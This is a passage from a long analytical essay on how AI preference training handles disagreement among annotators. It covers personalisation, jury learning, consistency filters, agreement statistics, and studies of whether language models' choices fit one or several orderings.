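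The problem grows when people differ in several ways at once. Suppose 60% of users share the majority's taste in each of formality, length and tone, and the three tastes are independent. A model that follows the majority on all three would then fully suit only about 22% of users (0.6³). Real tastes are probably correlated, which would raise that figure.

Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning it helps users with unusual preferences without harming anyone else. As evidence, she cites gains of 15–30% over models without personalisation on LaMP, a 2024 benchmark whose tasks include predicting the rating a user would give a product and writing a headline in an author's style. The gains show that a person's past behaviour helps predict what they will do next, but they are weaker evidence that people are better off with a personalised chatbot.

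Gârbacea also cites a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after people used language models extensively. She takes this to suggest that pooled training suppresses diversity of opinion. The result is a reason to worry about how chatbots affect people's writing, but it doesn't show that pooling is the cause. A personalised model that avoided controversy might have the same effect.

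Personal models are less expensive to run than they may seem, because developers can store a small set of adjustments for each user and apply them to a shared model. Gârbacea points to a system that serves thousands of such sets from a single graphics processor. Unstable preferences are a harder problem. A user may want detail one day and brevity the next, and what people say they want often differs from what they choose. She replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others change with the situation, so a model should learn which are which. That seems right in principle, but it requires more labels from each person, and personal models already have too few.

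### When everybody gets the same answer

Some systems cannot give each person their own answer. A website that shows everyone the same comments must either keep a given comment or remove it. Even if the developer has kept the annotators' standards separate, the system still needs a way to choose between them.

Even a method that seems neutral, such as averaging, affects whose preference prevails. Suppose a developer fits separate Bradley–Terry models to two equally large groups and averages their scores. The first group chooses a sympathetic reply over a practical one 95% of the time, so its model scores the sympathetic reply higher by log(95/5), or about 2.9. The second group chooses the practical reply 75% of the time, so its model scores that reply higher by log(75/25), or about 1.1. The average favours the sympathetic reply by about 0.9 because the first group's members choose more consistently,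 though they may not care more about the outcome. Other methods would let the larger group decide, protect the worst-off group, or apply another rule that produces a single policy.

Tan discusses a smaller version of the problem in parliaments with two houses. One could pool the members of both houses and look for an intention that most of them share, or work out each house's intention separately. Treating the houses separately prevents the larger one from outnumbering the smaller, but if their intentions conflict, a court needs another rule to decide between them.

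Defenders of jury learning can reply that it is better to choose a jury openly than implicitly. A developer who pools labels also chooses a jury, made up of whoever happened to do the work and weighted by how much each person did. A developer who specifies a jury has to defend the choice, can publish how the jurors split, and can change the jury's composition without collecting new labels. Outsiders can also check how many verdicts would change under a different jury.

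This is a good reason to keep annotators' standards apart until someone has to decide. But even on this view, whoever picks the jury sets the final standard. If a company gives five of twelve seats to people insulted by a comment, the verdict reflects the company's belief that those people's reactions deserve extra weight. That belief may be justified, but it doesn't come from the annotators' intentions.

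### Wishes that affect other people

Personalisation avoids the need for one answer only if each person's answer concerns only that person. A landlord may want help wording an advertisement so that families with children won't apply. A user may want a chatbot to confirm a false rumour about a neighbour. A model that learned these wishes accurately would satisfy its user but harm somebody who had no say.

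Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation. She would let models adapt freely in style, tone, length, format and level of expertise, because these mainly affect the user. Facts, safety-critical information and content that could harm other people would stay the same for everyone. On value-laden and sensitive topics, a model could adapt if users can see and correct what it has learned about them.

Gârbacea also accepts that a personalised model can harm its own user. It might learn which arguments a person finds hardest to resist, or satisfy their present tastes so completely that they never reconsider them. Models can also infer political views or health conditions from apparently innocent preferences, so keeping a detailed record of what each person wants creates a privacy risk that pooled labels mostly avoid. She recommends exposing users to different viewpoints, and notes that many people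 would prefer not to live in a filter bubble. Some critics call personalisation manipulative, and she replies that imposing the majority's tastes on everyone is manipulation too. That stretches the word, since a default can suit someone badly without exploiting their weaknesses.

Bounds on personalisation again require a common standard. Someone has to decide which replies count as harmful, what the facts are and which topics are sensitive, and users who disagree cannot each have their own bounds. Gârbacea suggests setting these bounds through open deliberation that people can contest, as legal systems do. Under her proposal, annotators or the public must therefore settle on one answer to fewer questions, but those still include the most disputed ones.

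### Tasks that can do without a single target

A developer can most easily do without a single target when the reply is private, the user can tell whether it suits them, and it mainly affects them. The user who cannot sleep is in this position. The model can keep both Ana's standard and Bashir's, and the user can ask for either comfort or a checklist. A single target is also easier to do without in brainstorming and fiction, because variety is part of what people want from them.

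Opinion research can also do without a single coherent target, because a distributional model can preserve the spread of answers, which is what the researchers want to know. The developer only needs to ask everyone the same question and draw a fair sample.

Moderating a public forum, grading an exam and deciding which requests to refuse all need one standard, because people have a claim to be treated alike or because the result affects people who did not ask for it. Many requests involve some choices that need one standard and others that can vary by user. When someone asks how to pick the lock on their own shed, a model can adjust the length and warmth of its instructions to suit them. But the decision to give strangers those instructions at all also affects other people, whose sheds could be broken into.

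## What lies behind disagreement: error, no opinion, or a different standard

The choice between merging annotators' standards and keeping them apart only arises if the standards differ. Suppose ten annotators compare two replies to the user who cannot sleep, and seven choose the checklist while three choose the page of sympathy. If the three misread the checklist, the developer can follow the seven. If all ten thought the replies equally good and clicked at random, there is no preference to recover. Random clicks would produce a split at least this uneven about 34% of the time. But if the three believe that a sleepless person needs comfort more than advice, someone has to choose which standard a merged label will favour.

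The rival views disagree largely about which of these cases is typical. Majority voting works well if disagreement comes from independent errors. Radin's complaint that most members never considered the question applies to people who have no opinion. Tan's aggregated intent and the proposal to keep intentions separate both require annotators who have real standards.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. It separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. Systematic variation may come from shared mistakes as well as from different values.

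### What agreement rates measure

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets for which they had each annotator's individual labels. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of replies, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, unless they all reported ties or slight preferences. By this measure, annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

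They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 50% by clicking at random, kappa is 0.4. Zhang and colleagues used a version for graded answers that squares the distance between two labels, so a gap of four steps counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the average squared distance between two annotators' labels was about 73% and 61% of what random pairing would produce.

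These are low figures, but they don't reveal the cause. Imagine three pools of annotators who choose between two replies:

- In the careless pool, everyone applies one standard but makes a mistake on 20% of pairs, independently of the others.
- In the divided pool, nobody makes mistakes, but half the annotators apply one standard and half another, and the standards conflict on 64% of pairs.
- In the indifferent pool, everyone agrees on 36% of pairs and has no opinion on the rest, so they guess.

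In every pool, two randomly chosen annotators agree 68% of the time, which gives an ordinary kappa of 0.36 if chance agreement is 50%. Adding annotators would reveal the correct answer in the careless pool but only the more popular standard in the divided pool. In the indifferent pool, the majority choice on 64% of pairs would be due to chance.

A high agreement rate can be just as hard to interpret. Detailed guidelines raised agreement in the hate speech experiment, but a developer can also raise it by choosing easier pairs or discarding those on which annotators disagree.

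### What divided the annotators

To find out why annotators diverged, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The table combines the four categories that concern refusals. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
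| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Refusals (four categories) | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual predilections, not annotators' mistakes. The small share of pairs with errors in a reply supports this. Even some of those may involve no mistake by an annotator, because two people can notice the same error and differ over how much it matters.

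But Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the replies and did not ask the annotators. When three of them coded the same pairs separately, their kappa was just under 0.6, so the categories leave room for judgement. They also coded only diverging pairs. Replies often differ in length, so even if annotators were guessing, many of these pairs would look like disputes about length. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the same features occur in pairs on which annotators agreed, and whether annotators would make the same choice again.

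Annotators can also disagree because a request is unclear. One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One reply described itself as a robust, scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Annotators who agree that a reply should do what the user wants can still differ here, because they are guessing what this user wanted, which is a question of fact that the user could settle.

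Standard reward models capture these divisions poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the gap between the scores it gave the two replies in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite replies, the gap was 1.34, nearly as large as when they agreed.

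### Answers from people without a settled view

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse introduced the term "non-attitudes" for answers with no opinion behind them. He found that, for many people and many policy issues, answers to the same question at different times had a correlation close to zero. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Results change dramatically when a survey offers "don't know" as an option.

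A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Patients and doctors may choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. People also sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher rating. A developer who switched from comparisons to ratings could reverse a label without anyone changing their values.

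Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to training data by sorting labels into four kinds. They would use only genuine preferences for training as they stand. They would exclude non-attitudes, which contain no information about values, and collect constructed preferences again with better questions. For measurement artefacts, which come from problems such as a misread scale, they would fix the task. Their main test is consistency, since someone with a genuine preference should give much the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded.

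Ghafouri and colleagues first looked at PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' replies. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them, about 20%, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The replies were identical in only 65 of the 136, so some of the gaps may reflect real differences between replies. They therefore classified only the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were the same.

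| Kind of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite answer to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

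The sample contains only people who had already contradicted themselves, so the 57% rate of non-attitudes cannot be generalised to all labels. The classification also relies on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly care about an exchange. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks or factual questions, and none came from the 18 cases involving opinions, values or set tasks. The paper claims more broadly that these problems are pervasive in value-laden judgements, but for those judgements its evidence points to constructed preferences rather than an absence of opinion.

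The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may even have thought it was fine each time without knowing what number to give a fine reply. Ghafouri and colleagues sensibly suggest asking only whether such replies are acceptable.

For their other test, Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent from the dataset in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues had asked 100 annotators to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 according to their own values, and had deliberately included many borderline prompts. An annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

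One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. These prompts may not be equivalent, since the whole group's average ratings for them were 79.6 and 64.7. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of individual instability. Its average ratings were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of annotators rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss this.

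### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable labels in PluriHarms push the results in one direction. Random noise around the right answer would do little damage. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of an annotator's ratings within each theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator rated prompts on the same theme no more consistently than prompts chosen at random.

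Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. Removing the less consistent half, those above the median, would raise the average of the whole pool by only about 6.6 points, half that gap. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels, drawing five annotators at a time and calling a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But in their appendix, 17 prompts flip when only the more consistent half serves on panels, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half does. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%, and the two counts together are 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them. Some borderline verdicts would also flip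 if a developer removed half the annotators at random.

A bigger problem is that the ratio can be the same for an annotator who follows a clear rule as for one who answers at random. Suppose half of a set of prompts concern self-harm and half concern tax, and within each theme half ask for background and half for instructions. Ana rates everything about self-harm 90 and everything about tax 10. Her ratio is 0 because her ratings never vary within a theme. Bashir rates every request for instructions 90 and every request for background 10. His ratio is about 1, as it would be if he had answered at random, even though he would give every prompt the same score next week.

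The filter may therefore remove people who judge a prompt by something other than its topic. That could also explain why the "inconsistent" annotators were more permissive. Someone who judges by topic will give high ratings to harmless questions about a dangerous topic, while someone who judges by what the user is asking for will rate some of them low. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict the ratio, so the filter probably doesn't remove one recognisable social group, though people with the same background can hold different standards.

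### Steady annotators who mean different things

A test that repeated the same prompts would not penalise Bashir, but it also would not show that he, Ana and Carol read "helpful" in three different ways. Each could judge the same pairs a month later, give the same answers as before and get a perfect score. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency tests cannot detect such differences, because the annotators have genuine preferences about different things.

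They recommend other methods, including interviews and differential item functioning, a technique from educational and psychological testing. It compares people who give similar scores overall to find items that one group scores differently. If two groups of annotators were equally generous on average, but one always scored terse checklists 20 points lower, the groups would probably be judging different qualities. But a developer has to know which groups to compare, and the result doesn't show whether they differ over the meaning of a word or over what users need.

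The remedy depends on that difference. If Ana and Bashir agree about what a sleepless person needs and only use "helpful" differently, a better definition will make their labels agree, and keeping two reward models would preserve a misunderstanding. To find out, the developer could tell both of them that "helpful" means practical. If Ana switches to the checklist and is content with the result, they disagreed only about the word. If she switches but says the model is now giving the wrong reply, she holds a different standard.

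Li and colleagues provide some evidence of different standards. Annotators who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more often tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ones. These and other personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, but random mistakes would not correlate with traits.

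People who rank prompts identically could still produce the same pattern if some of them habitually use higher numbers. Li and colleagues also found small effects that such a habit cannot explain. For example, annotators who leaned towards authority and power gave more weight to sexual content and less to fairness and harm to children.

### Several approved answers to one question

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement often reflects several valid points of view. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Both dates can be reasonable answers, and a reward model that learns to prefer one will suppress the other.

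To test the idea, they wrote prompts about issues that Malaysians discuss online, such as religion, language and work, and had three AI models answer each one. Twenty participants from a range of ethnic backgrounds judged the answers, with three participants for each of the 107 prompts in the final dataset. They marked every answer as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. They could approve any number of answers and were told that there was no single correct one.

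On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had approval from two or more of the three participants. A developer who kept only the most popular answer would discard the others, which Chua and colleagues call a hidden consensus. They infer that different frames of reference coexist, and think 79% is probably an underestimate.

However, participants approved answers very freely, giving 625 approvals in 963 ratings, or 64.9%. Suppose every participant had approved each answer with that probability, independently and without regard to its content:

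1. The chance that at least two of three participants approve a given answer is 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³, or about 71.7%.
2. The chance that at least two of three answers reach this majority is 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³, or about 80%.

| Answers with majority approval | Prompts in the study | Prompts expected from independent approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three | 85 | 86.1 |
| One | 21 | 18.4 |
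| None | 1 | 2.4 |

The results are almost exactly what weighted coin tosses would produce. A stricter check gives a similar result. More than one answer received unanimous approval on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected if approvals were independent, a difference of three or four prompts. The participants probably read the answers, but the 79% figure by itself is no evidence that they held different standards.

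Chua and colleagues considered whether some participants approved answers indiscriminately. They found that participants who approved more answers agreed with the consensus no less often. This is weak evidence against indiscriminate approval. An answer that one participant approves needs approval from only one of the other two to have majority support, so even a random approval would go to a majority-supported answer about 88% of the time.

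Approving two answers is also different from disagreeing about them. In 225 of the 321 cases in which a participant judged a prompt, they accepted more than one answer. A person who accepts both 1957 and 1963 may have a single standard that allows both. Even the paper's examples of hidden consensus include people who accepted more than one answer. On whether a private company should use Malay, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two of them also accepted one that explored language and national identity.

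The study shows that forcing people to pick one winner can hide how many of the answers they would accept. The participants' written reasons could reveal more. If some participants consistently approved pragmatic answers and rejected appeals to identity, while others consistently did the reverse, that would be good evidence that they hold different standards.

### Contradictory labels as faults to correct

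Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI take almost the opposite approach in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). They gathered 40 million pairs of replies from public datasets and set out to find the good labels among them. Human annotators checked a small part of the collection under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and AI models, but they made the final judgement themselves. The team trained a "gold" reward model on the checked labels to approximate what they call the "true" human preference distribution.

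In the large-scale stage, software kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either a panel of AI judges or the team's best reward model. It discarded contradictory pairs. The team then tried "recycling" them by swapping the preferred and rejected replies, and described the swapped labels as corrected.

This worked well on the team's own measures. Their best 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks when trained on 26 million selected pairs, and 88.6 with swapped pairs added. Its score on a benchmark of real human preferences rose from 77.3 to 79.8. Adding unselected data barely helped, regardless of the amount.

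The team's experiment on human checking suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, their checks raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. With the full protocol, which included outside tools, the gain was 3.2 points. A search engine can correct an annotator's factual mistake, but not a preference for sympathetic replies. But the full protocol also gave annotators a specific guideline for each pair, so part of the gain may come from applying one standard.

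Higher benchmark scores cannot show whether annotators disagreed because of error, no opinion, or a different standard. A benchmark usually stores one preferred reply per pair, so a model can improve its score by following the majority's standard more closely. Reversing the training labels of a minority who applied a different standard would therefore raise the score, even if none of them had made a mistake.

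Liu and colleagues, however, reserved pairs with original human labels for the smaller first stage, so the swaps in the large automatic stage mostly reversed machine-generated labels. In the first stage, they also recorded how objective and how controversial each comparison was. A developer could use those records to correct labels on mathematics and code while leaving those on disputed questions unchanged.

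### A study that could tell the causes apart

Repeated choices by the same person help distinguish lasting disagreement from noise. A developer would also need many labels on the same pair to separate error, lack of opinion and different standards. The table shows what would happen if 20 annotators from each of the three imaginary pools judged every pair twice.

| Pool | Split among 20 annotators | How often annotators repeat their own choice |
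|---|---|---|
| Careless | About 16 to 4 on every pair | 68% |
| Divided | Unanimous on 36% of pairs, about 10 to 10 on the rest | 100% |
| Indifferent | Unanimous on 36% of pairs, about 10 to 10 on the rest | 68% overall, 50% on the split pairs |

The developer needs both measurements, because divided and indifferent annotators can produce the same splits, and indifferent and careless annotators can have the same repeat rate. Real pools will contain a mixture of these annotators, so the developer would have to look at the results pair by pair. An "unsure" option would directly identify some cases where annotators have no opinion.

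Ghafouri and colleagues recommend separating repeated items by at least 20 others, preferably in different sessions, so that annotators do not just remember their earlier choices. They suggest 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough for a rough screen, though someone who guesses every time will still match at least 14 of 20 earlier choices about 6% of the time.

The study would need three further steps to deal with stable answers that are not simply different values:

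- **Rewording:** annotators judge some pairs again with the same request in different words. People who repeat their choice under one wording but change it under another have probably constructed it from the wording.
- **Correction:** annotators see reliable evidence about disputed facts, such as the right dose of a drug, and judge again. Those who had trusted a confident mistake should change their choice, while those who care more about tone may not.
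- **Definition:** annotators explain their choices, then judge again under a precise definition of "helpful". Disagreement that disappears came from the word, provided the annotators endorse the new result and are not merely complying with it.

A developer could run the core of this study on a sample. If 20 annotators each judged 200 pairs twice, they would produce 8,000 labels. This would cost $4,000 at 50 cents per label, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use as an illustration. The sample should include pairs from each kind of task, because annotators who make careless mistakes about arithmetic may hold firm and conflicting views about refusals.

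## Whether a model trained on pooled judgements acts on one standard

A chatbot might behave as if it had one standard even if the annotators who judged its replies hold several. The reward model's scores don't show whether it does, because they rank any set of replies. But the language model learned from a vast amount of text before any annotator judged its replies, and it can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so researchers have to measure whether its choices fit a single ranking.

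### Choices that fit one scale

The main evidence that such models act on one standard comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, they asked each question ten times with the events in each order and recorded how often each event won. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so software picked the most informative, mainly those with similar estimated scores and few earlier comparisons.

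They then gave each event a mean score and a spread, using the same formula as distributional preference learning, and checked how well the scores predicted a model's choices. The predictions became steadily more accurate as models grew more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of events formed a cycle, compared with 25% if every choice were a coin toss.

Larger models also gave more consistent answers to linked questions. The score of a gamble was closer to the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

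One step in the method makes the models look more coherent. When a model had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever event was listed first, and averaging over both orders turned this into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues treat these answers as a way of expressing indifference, and their scores predict choices much better when they do. Someone who counted the answers as inconsistency would find the models less coherent.

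The study also doesn't show that annotators' labels produced the coherence. It compared small chat models with large ones, all from 2024 or earlier, rather than comparing one model before and after training on labels.

### A stricter test

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a large experiment on human moral judgement. Each model judged every pair in both orders and under four wordings.

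Choices can conflict with a single scale without forming a cycle, so the researchers tested for strong stochastic transitivity. This requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The condition holds if every item has one score and the same kind of random noise affects them all, because the score gap between A and C is then at least as large as either of the other two gaps.

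A pool fails this test if 55% of its annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 55% of the time and B always beats C, so A should always beat C, but it does so only 55% of the time. The pool fails even though the majority preferences still rank the replies A, B, C.

Real choices are noisy, so some failures will occur by chance. The researchers allowed for this in four steps:

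1. Measure how far each trio falls short of the required rate, and average the shortfalls.
2. Fit a curve in which an item wins more often the further its Borda count exceeds its opponent's.
3. Simulate 1,000 datasets from that curve, which has no real violations, with as many comparisons as in the original.
4. Check whether the real shortfall is larger than the simulated ones.

The inconsistency exceeded chance for every model on every task, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. The typical excess was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is too small to matter.

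Chawla and colleagues' claim that no single set of scores, "however noisy", can explain these results is too strong. Their test assumes the same noise for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues gave each event its own spread. The reply full of jokes described earlier had a high average score and a wide spread. It would beat the plain reply 58% of the time and the poor reply 88% of the time, while the plain reply would beat the poor one 99.8% of the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity even though they all come from a single scale.

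### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model behaves as if it contained several orderings, each consistent on its own. Every answer first draws an ordering k with probability π_k. The model then tosses a fair coin with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula using that ordering's scores, θ_k:

P(i chosen over j) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) sigmoid(θ_ik − θ_jk)]

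They allowed up to five orderings and summarised the result as an effective number of orderings, e^(−Σ π_k log π_k), where π_k is the weight of ordering k. This equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. The human votes on the Moral Machine dilemmas split into three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.57.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
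|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The four fits marked with an asterisk converged poorly, so their numbers are unreliable. Numbers close to five may also be unreliable, because five was the maximum allowed. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

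A model can have an effective number of 1.00 and still make incoherent choices, because 1.00 means only that extra orderings didn't help to account for those choices. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B fits one ordering, in which it spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. But its choices still broke strong stochastic transitivity, by about 3 percentage points more than chance would explain.

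A high number of orderings also doesn't show that a model has absorbed several sets of values. City populations have one correct order, yet it took about two or more orderings to describe the answers of four of the seven models. The same was true of four models on half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. This looks like confusion about Denver, and similar confusion could explain some of the orderings of jokes and people.

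The mixture usually predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. It was not compared with a single scale that gives each item its own spread. The fit uses only how often the model chose each item over each other item, and different mixtures can sometimes produce the same percentages. The inferred orderings may therefore describe a model's choices well without matching anything inside it. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the orderings describe the choices.

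### Annotators or pretraining

These orderings could come from annotators who applied different standards, or from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values. Chawla and colleagues mention both sources but do not trace any ordering to either. Gemma 4 31B's ordering of the moral dilemmas resembles the most common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but the human votes came from participants in the Moral Machine experiment, so the resemblance is not evidence of what Google's annotators wanted.

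Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that pretraining can give a reward model biases that preference labels don't remove. They studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama, Meta's family of language models, or Gemma, Google's. One developer had trained reward models on both with the same preference data. When these models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one favoured versions of "Freedom".

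Across the ten models and many similar questions, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, a moderate difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The pretrained models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words before any preference training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings, and found the difference "surprisingly durable".

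Annotators probably never had to choose between "love" and "freedom" as complete replies, so a model's preference between them may come from pretraining rather than from their labels. The same could be true whenever a user's request differs from those the annotators judged.

Mazeika and colleagues also suspect pretraining. They found that more capable models had more similar scores, even across companies, and suggested that overlapping pretraining text was the cause. They didn't test this, and similar annotator guidelines might also make different companies' models similar.

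### How much the annotators change

Annotators affect the finished model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. They trained seven language models on the ratings with direct preference optimisation, then used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' replies.

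Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White participants' ratings gave scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The paper describes these gaps as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, which is modest, but they held across the seven models.

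The gaps may not come from different standards. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original replies higher for emotional awareness, so training on their ratings may have changed the models less. People within each group also did not share a single standard. On toxicity, agreement within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 by Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

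Ali and colleagues also varied what they did when participants disagreed about toxicity.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first participant's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, a larger difference than any between groups of annotators. Part of the effect may come from the amount of data. Participants disagreed on about 85% of the replies, so the unanimous set probably contained fewer than 300 of the 1,761. But averaging still worked much better than taking the first rating, although both leave one rating per reply.

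GPT-4o-mini scored all the models by one standard of toxicity. A model could perfectly match the judgements of the participants who trained it and still get a worse score because those participants judged toxicity differently from GPT-4o-mini. The study therefore shows that annotators and aggregation rules affect a model, but it doesn't show that any model learned what its annotators wanted.

### Coherence is not fidelity

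A model can act on one consistent standard that nobody who trained it holds. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They derived this figure from fitted curves, and they note that the model's answer to a direct question may contradict it. But if the figure is even roughly right, it reflects a preference within a fairly coherent set that OpenAI's annotators are very unlikely to have intended.

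Pooling can produce the same result even when pretraining contributes nothing. In the 55–45 pool, a language model that followed the fitted scores exactly would pass every test of coherence while acting on a ranking that no annotator holds.

A model can also fail a coherence test because it reflects its annotators accurately. If it reproduced the percentages in the 55–45 pool exactly, it would break strong stochastic transitivity, as the pool does. So the orderings that Chawla and colleagues found are not necessarily a fault in training, which would have succeeded if the developer wanted the model to preserve the annotators' disagreement and the orderings matched the annotators' own.

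Testing whether a model follows a standard requires knowing what the standard is. Mazeika and colleagues came close to such a test when they retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match a simulated citizens' assembly. A larger Llama model played six citizens per question, with profiles based on US census data. Retraining raised the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of test questions. Training can therefore move a model's choices towards a chosen standard. But the citizens were simulated, and the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model learns what real annotators would want in unfamiliar cases.

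### An experiment with known standards

A developer could test fidelity by giving different pools of annotators different rules, then checking which rule the trained model follows. Christian and colleagues held the labels fixed and changed the pretrained model. This experiment would vary both:

1. Write pairs of replies to anxious users that differ in sympathy and practical advice, and keep length and other features balanced.
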